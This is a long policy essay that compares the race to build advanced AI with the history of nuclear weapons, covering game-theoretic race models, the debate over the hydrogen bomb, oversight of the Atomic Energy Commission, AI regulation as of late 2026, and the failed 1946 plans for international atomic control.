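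Suppose two teams are racing, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team cuts its safety level, *s*, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth *s*, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster 0.01 more likely, so it loses 0.01 × ½. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = ½. Neither team can then do better by changing only its own safety level, which economists call a Nash equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

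If both teams took every precaution, each would have a 50% chance of success, but in equilibrium each has only 25%. Yet a team that was careful on its own would risk losing the race to the other.

For *n* teams that know nothing about capabilities, the chance of disaster is

1 − *µ*/(*en*)

or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. These give the following chances of disaster:

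| Teams | Hostility *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More hostility between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and if capability matters a great deal, extra teams make a weak one less likely to win. A higher *µ* lowers the risk because capability then counts for more than cutting corners.

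In this model, teams are always at least as safe when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, as when every team's capability is public. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so the leader is less careful when a rival is close behind. Teams that know nothing all behave as if they were average.

That result is compatible with Belfield's main advice, which is to find out whether there is a race at all. In the model, every team is already racing, so the result applies to news that a rival is close behind but not to news that the rival has stopped. The Allies could have learned that Germany had stopped, and a team without rivals has no reason to skimp on safety.

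### Which assumptions matter

The results depend most on the assumption that safety precautions slow developers down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion page on the forum LessWrong, objected that developers may need some kinds of safety to make their systems work in the real world. For example, an AI agent that deletes its user's files is unsafe and hard to sell. The assumption better fits precautions that customers don't notice, such as waiting another two months to test for rare dangers.

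The model also assumes a single finish line and one winner. If second place is nearly as good, teams have less to gain from taking risks. It assumes that all the teams understand the danger equally well, but in practice the team most inclined to dismiss a risk may be the quickest to take it. The teams in the model choose only once, with no regulator and no chance to make an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several of these simplifications. The percentages therefore only illustrate how the parts of a race affect each other and are not forecasts for AI.

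Stafford and colleagues published a more elaborate model in 2022, which combines an arms race with a race for a patent. Hatz summarises their most surprising result, that safety work can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a government would accept a 15% risk of disaster to be first. Its early system carries a 30% risk, so it plans to wait for a later version with a 10% risk. Safety researchers then halve the risk of every version. The early system now carries a 15% risk, so the government deploys it at once, and the risk it takes rises from 10% to 15%. If it had waited, the risk would have fallen to 5%. The safety work helps only if the government does not use all of the improvement to deploy sooner, and it is most tempted to do so when a rival is close.

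### Are the AI companies racing?

The leading AI companies say they are racing. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, pointed to competitors "blazing ahead", according to *The AI Race*, an unsigned essay from Futures Garden. The companies release competing models within weeks of each other, publish test scores and hire each other's staff, so each has a fair idea of where the others stand. In the model, it is dangerous for rivals to be close and also well informed about each other.

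Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging mergers was the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. OpenAI promised something similar in its 2018 charter, saying that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. It has never done so. Founders and staff have more often added to the number of teams by leaving to start new companies, as the group that left OpenAI to start Anthropic did.

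In 2022, Belfield defined an AI "sprint" as spending 0.4% of American output a year, or about $84 billion. Investment in AI data centres has since far exceeded that, without any government having to declare a race.

### Are the United States and China racing?

The American government says openly that it wants to win the AI race. It called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and President Trump expressed the same aim when he rejected a slowdown in 2026. But these statements don't establish an agreed point at which the race would be won. Officials use "winning" to cover chip sales, military uses and the spread of American products abroad, as well as AGI.

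The evidence on whether China is racing is mixed. In 2017 its government set a goal of making the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on getting industry, public services and consumers to use AI, with a target of 70% adoption in key areas by 2027. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said the company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has spoken of building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

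A state could be running a secret project that published plans don't mention, and anyone who follows Groves's rule would assume that one exists. There are better ways to check now than in 1943, since satellites can photograph large data centres and customs records reveal some chip purchases, though neither shows what a company is training. Chinese laboratories also still publish detailed papers and release the weights of many models. By Peierls's reasoning, it would be more worrying if their best researchers suddenly stopped publishing.

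American limits on chip exports, in force since October 2022, have some features of a security dilemma. American officials describe them as a defence against Chinese military uses of AI. Chinese officials call them an attempt to hold China back, and in May 2024 the Chinese government set up another fund, of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), for its own chip industry.

### Is it an arms race at all?

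Most of the scholars in Hatz's survey say that AI development is not an arms race, though they accept that there could be one in military AI. One of them, Joslyn Barnhart, prefers the comparison with the Space Race, in which both sides competed largely for prestige. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread a new technology through their economies over several decades, not necessarily those that invented it. If he is right about AI, a lead of a few months matters little. Tooze and the participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting stress that AI is a commercial venture, not a state programme.

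These objections are convincing for AI as it has been used so far, but weaker against the fear that AI will soon automate AI research, because a lead of a few months could then grow quickly. Nobody can settle this from the history of earlier technologies, because none of them could improve itself.

There are also respectable arguments for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States needs a comfortable lead over China so that it has time to work on safety when the danger is greatest. The public-information version of the model is consistent with this, since the leader's safety rises with its lead. But safety in that version is the lead divided by hostility, so measures that double both leave safety unchanged. Supporters can also point to 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb years before American officials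 expected it to. A democracy that stopped developing AI because it wrongly believed its rival had stopped could find it hard to recover.

### The call for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, said that China was racing towards AGI. Critics such as the journalist Garrison Lovely replied that the commission had offered little evidence of this. The proposal would have made AGI an explicit goal of the US government, which might itself have convinced Chinese leaders that they were in a race.

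In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued more generally that such a project would endanger the security it was meant to protect. They start from the beliefs that would justify it, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a rival about to lose would have strong reasons to attack first. Racing would also make the developers more likely to lose control of the system, and if they kept control, a few people would hold enough power to threaten democracy at home.

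Katzke and Futerman also dispute that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The two-team example above is a prisoner's dilemma, since a team gains by cutting safety even when its rival is perfectly careful. Katzke and Futerman see the race between governments as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, because winning a reckless race might destroy the winner too. This is true only if both governments take the risk of losing control seriously. A leader who thinks the risk is small is still in a prisoner's dilemma, and the other side may not be able to tell what that leader thinks.

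### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, also opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argued that China would not stand by while the United States built a decisive weapon where Chinese satellites could see it. They proposed relying on "mutual assured AI malfunction", named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

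In their version, any state that tries to dominate the world with superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Spies could interfere from inside, hackers could corrupt a training run, and as a last resort a rival could bomb the data centre. Knowing this, no state would try. In their view, the threat is largely in place already, and governments should make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection.

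Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, replied in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). They doubted that states could see clearly enough how close a rival was to superintelligence, agree on what should trigger an attack, or be confident that sabotage would stop the project. Nuclear deterrence did not have the first problem in the same form, because a missile launch is visible, while progress towards superintelligence may be gradual and happen inside a computer. Sabotage might not stop a project because the developer could keep copies of its model weights elsewhere. A strike on a data centre in either country would also be an attack on a nuclear-armed state.

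States have tried such sabotage before. In 1943 and 1944 Norwegian saboteurs and Allied bombers attacked the production and shipment of heavy water in occupied Norway to keep Germany from building a bomb. The attacks did real damage to German reactor research, but Germany had no bomb programme to stop. The sinking of a ferry carrying the last of the heavy water also killed Norwegian civilians. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it could start up. Saddam Hussein's government responded with a larger and better-hidden weapons programme, which foreign inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

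## Who had the power to stop or slow the work?

In the United States, a president could have halted work on nuclear weapons at any time, and Congress could have refused to pay for it. But both usually wanted the weapons sooner, and the scientists who tried to stop the hydrogen bomb in 1949 could only give advice. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to train and release. As of December 2026, no American law written for AI lets an official block a dangerous model.

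When judging any group of overseers, it helps to ask whether they knew enough, whether they were independent of the people building the technology, whether they could say no, and whether the builders obeyed them.

### The wartime committees

Most members of Congress did not know that they were paying for an atomic bomb. Officials hid the money in the army's budget and told the leaders of the House and Senate about the bomb only in 1944. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, asked about a huge building site at Hanford, Washington, where the Manhattan Project later made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him the site was part of a very important secret project, and Truman called off his inquiry. Truman got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945.

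The Interim Committee, which advised on using the bomb, knew far more. But Stimson chaired it, and its members included Bush and Conant, who had directed the research, so it was not independent of the people building the bomb. It also had no power to block the bomb's use. One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, wrote on 27 June 1945 that Japan should have a few days' warning, but his dissent made no difference. The government followed the other members' advice, but this is weak evidence of influence, because they had recommended what the army was already preparing to do.

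### A civilian commission and its overseers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the work from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilians whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The act also set up a nine-member General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired first. The committee's legal duty was to advise the commission on "scientific and technical matters" (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952, *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*). Physical scientists dominated the committee so completely that the commission needed separate advisers on the life sciences (Hewlett and Duncan, *Atomic Shield*).

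Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives. By law the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and it handled every bill on atomic energy. Its members knew much more than Congress had known during the war, and they had real power over the programme. But they did not automatically hear from the best-informed scientists. At one meeting the General Advisory Committee agreed that, because it worked for the commission, it should not give the Joint Committee its minutes or commit to advising it.

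### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and a few colleagues pressed for the fastest possible development of a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". Nobody yet had a workable design. York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, counts Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, and Senator Brien McMahon among their allies. McMahon chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had more power to slow the work than any other committee.

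The commission consulted its nine scientific advisers, eight of whom met on 29 and 30 October. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written that, although he disliked the idea of going ahead, he could not conclude that the United States should hold back.

In its report the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of success within five years. It could see no way to be sure of a design except by building and exploding it. Since designers could keep adding fuel, only the means of delivery would limit the bomb's size. The members had in mind a weapon with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs. The area that a blast damages grows more slowly than its energy, roughly as

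area ratio = (energy ratio)^(2/3)

which gives about 22 to 100 times the area, close to the committee's own range of 20 to 100. Hardly any military target is that large. The members concluded that using such a weapon would mean killing civilians on a vast scale.

All eight opposed an all-out effort to build the Super, but they disagreed about how firmly the United States should promise not to build it. They still supported other work on nuclear weapons. The same report recommended studying how to make more uranium and plutonium, developing atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continuing work on "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient.

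Conant wrote the majority opinion, and five others signed it, including Lee DuBridge, who later advised Nixon during the review of biological weapons, and Oppenheimer. They thought the United States should never build the Super, whatever the Soviet Union did, because it "might become a weapon of genocide". They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation if the Soviet Union ever used a Super.

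Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger moral language in their minority opinion, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they tied the American promise to an invitation to other countries to promise the same. They thought this could work even without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test. This was reasonable to expect, since the United States had recently detected the Soviet atomic test, but a country could still do much of the work in secret before its first test.

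### Truman's decision

Three of the five commissioners, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, also opposed a crash programme. Strauss and Gordon Dean supported one. Lilienthal wanted to build more fission weapons, announce that the United States would not go ahead with the Super, and reopen talks on international control. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want the Soviet Union to be the only country with a hydrogen bomb. Supporters generally argued that holding back would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender.

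Most of the people Truman consulted about the hydrogen bomb were "flying blind", according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. The advisory committee's case rested partly on the size of the American stockpile, but George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, never knew how many bombs his country had and never asked. The committee wanted to release enough information for a public statement. Truman insisted on keeping even the existence of the debate secret, though a senator accidentally revealed it on television.

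On 31 January 1950 Truman met Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. By Lilienthal's account, the meeting took seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that the United States had no choice. He announced that day that the work would continue. In March, after the public learned that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, Truman made the programme urgent. Truman thus weighed the committee's warning and overruled it, whereas Szilard's petition never reached him.

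### The case against Oppenheimer

In November 1953 William Borden, who had been the Joint Committee's chief of staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. The commission, which Strauss now chaired, then brought formal charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's past links with communists and lies he had told security officers in 1943, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

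At the hearing in April 1954, the commission's lawyer asked whether the majority opinion had opposed only a crash programme. Oppenheimer replied, "No. It opposed the program," according to the extracts in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. Rabi told the panel that a consultant's advice did not justify such a proceeding. "If you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him," he said (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

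The panel found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. On 29 June 1954 the commissioners agreed by four votes to one. They cited his character and associations, and denied that his advice had counted against him. That denial is hard to accept entirely, given the charge about the hydrogen bomb and the hours of questions on it. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision because the process had been flawed. The case gave other advisers a clear reason to keep quiet, though nobody can count how many did.

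### Would it have been safe to wait?

York had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which designed hydrogen bombs, so he was not defending his own earlier work when he concluded that Oppenheimer's committee had been right. He imagined that the United States had held back in 1950 while the Soviet Union ignored its example. The Soviet test of August 1953, which used some fusion, would then have set off an American crash programme. York compared two versions of what might have followed:

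| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable outcome | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible outcome | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

At worst, the United States would have been about five months behind. York thought a gap of a few months meant little, because it takes years to go from a first test to a large number of weapons. The United States also had a fission bomb with the force of 500,000 tons of TNT, which it tested in November 1952. He thought Soviet scientists would probably have taken longer without the American hydrogen bomb test of 1952, which showed them that a much larger bomb was possible and produced fallout that might have helped them work out how to build one.

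Soviet scientists later disputed parts of this. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his officials would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and continued their own work. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, said his country could not yet analyse fallout well enough to learn from the 1952 test.

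Sakharov's reply counts heavily against the hope that an American example would have led to mutual restraint, though York gave that much less than an even chance. It does little to weaken York's claim about safety, because the Soviet Union goes ahead anyway in both of his scenarios. York's timetable for the American bomb is less secure. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam thought of the successful design in 1951, during a programme that Truman had ordered, and nobody can predict when an invention will come. If it had taken two years longer, the Soviet Union might have been the only country with such bombs until 1958. Even then the United States would have had far more nuclear weapons. At the end of 1953 it had about 1,200, and the Soviet Union had about 120.

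Truman knew none of these dates, but he knew that the Soviet Union had just tested an atomic bomb, years earlier than the CIA had thought likely. His fear was reasonable. The committee's answer that the existing bombs were enough to deter an attack was also reasonable, and he can hardly have examined it in seven minutes.

### Promoter and regulator

The Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, tested them and told the public whether the tests were safe. In 1954 Congress gave it a similar double role in civilian nuclear power. A new Atomic Energy Act let private companies own reactors and made the commission responsible for both encouraging the industry and licensing its reactors.

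In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission's own safety advisers reported that they lacked the evidence to be sure a planned experimental reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission withheld their report and approved construction. Trade unions sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radioactivity escaped. By then, Congress had required the commission to publish its safety advisers' reports.

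The criticism grew as companies ordered more reactors. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the commission's approach to environmental reviews made "a mockery" of the law. In hearings that began the next year, some of the commission's own researchers said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as it claimed. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed civilian reactors, while a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons.

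The new regulator could refuse companies permission to operate, and they obeyed. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been asleep on duty, and the plant stayed closed for two years. Critics still complain that the regulator is too close to the industry. It also had no authority over weapons plants. The Department of Energy went on supervising the safety of its own plants, and the outside board that Congress created in 1988 can only make recommendations.

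### Who can refuse an AI model?

The table gives the position in December 2026. The last row describes a bill, which Congress has not passed.

| Overseer | Can refuse a release? | Can refuse a training run? | If a company goes ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's board and chief executive | Yes | Yes | They can dismiss or overrule staff |
| Company's safety team | Usually only advises | Usually only advises | Its leaders can overrule the team |
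| Embedded outside evaluators | No legal power | No legal power | They can object, within the terms of their access |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No penalty |
| US testing institute and National Security Agency | No | No | No penalty |
| European Commission | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | No | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | No | Penalties for breaking rules on disclosure, reporting or audits |
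| White House accord | No | No | No penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, in an emergency | Not yet law |

### Company boards and outside evaluators

A company's board has the clearest power to refuse, but that power can be weak in practice, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. On 17 November the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered them jobs. Altman was back in under a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The dispute was not about whether to release a particular model, but it showed that a board could have legal authority over a company and be unable to use it. The directors had also been poorly informed. One of them,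 Helen Toner, later said they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

OpenAI has since strengthened the safety committee of its Foundation's board. The committee can halt a release under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board, although nearly all the Foundation's other directors did at the time.

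Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks, compares the heads of AI companies with an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Voters elect the president and Congress can remove them, while company heads answer to investors. Companies sometimes hold back, and Gibbons gives the example of OpenAI's recent delay of its most advanced model, but the people who decided to wait can change their minds. She notes that in June Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for the government to be able to stop the deployment of risky models.

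The outside evaluators that Anthropic has admitted, and that OpenAI has promised to admit, are in much the same position as Oppenheimer's advisory committee. They can know more than any other outsider, but the company can disregard their advice. They are also less secure in one way, because Congress created the committee by law, while evaluators need the company's permission to work inside it.

### Government testers

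The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have staff who can test advanced models, sometimes before release. Both rely on voluntary agreements, and the British institute has no legal power to stop a model, so Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) overstates its role by crediting it with "direct oversight". CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. Its position resembles that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote and regulate nuclear energy.

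President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for secret tests run by the National Security Agency (NSA) and a period of government review before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order expressly creates no compulsory licensing. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the NSA's director decides which models to include. The agency does not sell AI, but it has worked with Anthropic, so it is both a customer and an examiner. The secrecy may stop hackers from learning about a model's weaknesses, but it also keeps outsiders from checking the tests.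 Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the arrangement.

The US government has also punished a company for refusing. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it insisted on limits on military use of its models in surveillance and autonomous weapons. Courts found this unlawful, according to Gibbons. As in Oppenheimer's case, officials used a security label against someone who had disagreed with them. But Anthropic could go to court and still had other customers, while Oppenheimer lost his government work for good.

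### Powers in law

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. Developers do not need its permission before a release, so a dangerous model could be in use before officials act. Chinese regulators require companies to assess and register many chatbots before offering them to the public, although much of the assessment is about political content.

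California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's legislators first passed a version that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had that ban removed. Illinois requires safety audits, and California has set up a process for approving auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). These laws can give overseers better information and make some of them more independent, but they do not give anyone the power to refuse a release.

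The White House has opposed some of this state legislation. In February it called a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump's AI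 Accord* notes that it has no penalties or supervising agency and does not specify who the auditors will be or exactly what they must test.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. This could expose them to legal trouble, because private plaintiffs have already sued AI companies under antitrust law, accusing them of coordinating to slow development. Unless a law permits it, slowing down together may be riskier for the companies than going ahead separately.

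On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which is supposed to both keep the United States ahead in AI and report on the risks within 120 days. The force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). One of the four, Andrew Ferguson, has more power in his other job as head of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies. Baker Botts expects the commission to compel testimony and documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). However, the investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices and is not a safety review before release.

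### What Congress might do

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in June 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". It would also require independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This would be the first American power to stop a training run on safety grounds. But the word "imminent" could make it hard to use, since officials would need strong evidence about a model that might not be finished. The Commerce Department, which would hold the power, also promotes American business. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators had been drafting their own plan, which would let the government block unsafe models and would override state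 AI laws.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump can still veto their bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the two members of Congress who wrote the FRONTIER Act is rewriting it to keep stricter state laws in force, and may go ahead without her Republican partner. Some members also want a special panel on AI, but incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one in the House to protect their own authority. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee, lost the 1 December contest to lead the Senate Democrats. Such a committee could build the expertise that Congress lacked in 1943, but it might not slow the work, since McMahon had both expertise and authority in 1949 and used them to press for the hydrogen bomb.

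## Why did international control of atomic energy fail, and what came later?

In 1946 the American and Soviet governments each presented a plan to rid the world of atomic bombs. Each plan required the other side to take the greater risk first, and by the end of the year the talks had failed. Governments later agreed to more limited measures. Inspectors began to count the uranium and plutonium in civilian plants, most countries promised never to build nuclear weapons, and the two superpowers agreed on limits they could check. These agreements took decades, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

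### Bohr's approach to Roosevelt and Churchill

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became an adviser at Los Alamos. He thought the Allies should approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was usable, because an offer made afterwards would look like a threat. He made this case to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. His memorandum to Roosevelt warned of an arms race and called for a full exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some "guarantee of common security". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that Bohr did not explain how control would work, what stages it would go through or what would happen to existing plants.

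His immediate request was only that the Allies tell Stalin the project existed and begin to discuss control. This would have revealed little, since Soviet spies already knew of the project.

Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impact, but Roosevelt mainly thought Bohr might be a security risk. Churchill thought he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. In September, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to keep the secret and to investigate Bohr's activities. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not say that it was atomic.

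In November 1945, Vannevar Bush worked out a sequence of steps toward international control. Countries would first share basic science, then admit UN inspectors and exchange information about raw materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. The State Department's version, a month later, let one stage begin before the previous one was complete. Secretary of State James Byrnes then left key passages about the stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow. This upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back. In Moscow, Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly set it up in January 1946.

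### The plans of 1946

Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to prepare a detailed American policy. The committee relied on a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal. Oppenheimer, the only nuclear physicist in the group, taught the others how a bomb works and drafted much of their report, which they finished in March.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would have to work out whether a government meant to use its plants for power or for bombs while that government tried to mislead them. The report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own every uranium mine and every plant that could make material for bombs. Governments could still do research and run power stations under licence. Any government found running its own enrichment plant would be in violation, whatever the plant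 was for. The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would end up far ahead if the scheme broke down.

Power stations would run on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would mix with another form of the same element to make it useless as an explosive. The consultants admitted that a skilled government could undo this, and Groves and several scientists attacked the idea as soon as the report became public. Diluted uranium is useless for a bomb until someone enriches it again, but dilution does not work for plutonium, because nearly every mixture a reactor produces can be used in a bomb.

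Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the UN commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and rewrote parts of it. He left mining and refining largely to private companies, added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. He presented his plan on 14 June. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first.

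| Plan | What it would have controlled | Who would give up what first | Who could veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr, July 1944 | Not worked out | The United States and Britain would tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project | Not discussed |
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | An international authority would own all mines and all plants usable for weapons | The United States would hand over plants and material in phases, once the authority existed | Not discussed |
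| Baruch, June 1946 | The authority would own or manage dangerous plants, and license or inspect the rest | All countries would reveal their uranium resources, and the United States would give up its bombs last | Nobody, where atomic violations were concerned |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | The weapons themselves, through a ban on making or using them | The United States would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect | The five permanent members of the Security Council |

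Much of the public argument was about the veto, although it mattered less than Baruch claimed. If one country began building bombs, the others could respond however they liked, even by going to war, regardless of the Security Council's rules. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed this out in September 1946. He also made a more important criticism of the order of the steps, comparing the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch wanted to see both cards before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Gromyko's plan was just as one-sided, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had looked for a Soviet weapons programme.

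Neither government slowed its own work during the talks. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December. Five days later the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further.

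### Why the talks failed

Stalin's aims are the simplest explanation for the failure and may be sufficient. He had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and there is little sign that he would have stopped it for a treaty. Foreign inspectors would have learned how far behind he was and where his plants were. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe that the Soviet government did not expect the United States to accept Gromyko's plan and offered it mainly as propaganda. They add that historians have studied the Soviet side much less than the American side. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946 and made it harder for American supporters of international control to argue for trust.

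American officials had reasons of their own to keep the bomb. The army had shrunk after the war, and they counted on atomic weapons to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Some hoped the monopoly would win concessions in other negotiations. Most thought it would last for years, so they saw little harm in keeping the bomb until international controls were working. Secrecy kept them from knowing how few bombs the country had. In January 1946 military planners assumed the air force could use 196 bombs, when there were about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the actual size of the stockpile in 1947.

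Domestic politics explains the terms of the Baruch Plan better than it explains the plan's failure. Truman needed someone Congress would accept, and he chose Baruch, who wanted the plan to carry his own name. Congress was also deciding whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. Conservatives who backed military control tended to oppose international control as well, while the scientists who favoured international control spent much of their effort on the domestic law. But even a better-drafted version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have put an international agency in charge of mines on Soviet territory, which the Soviet government was unlikely to accept.

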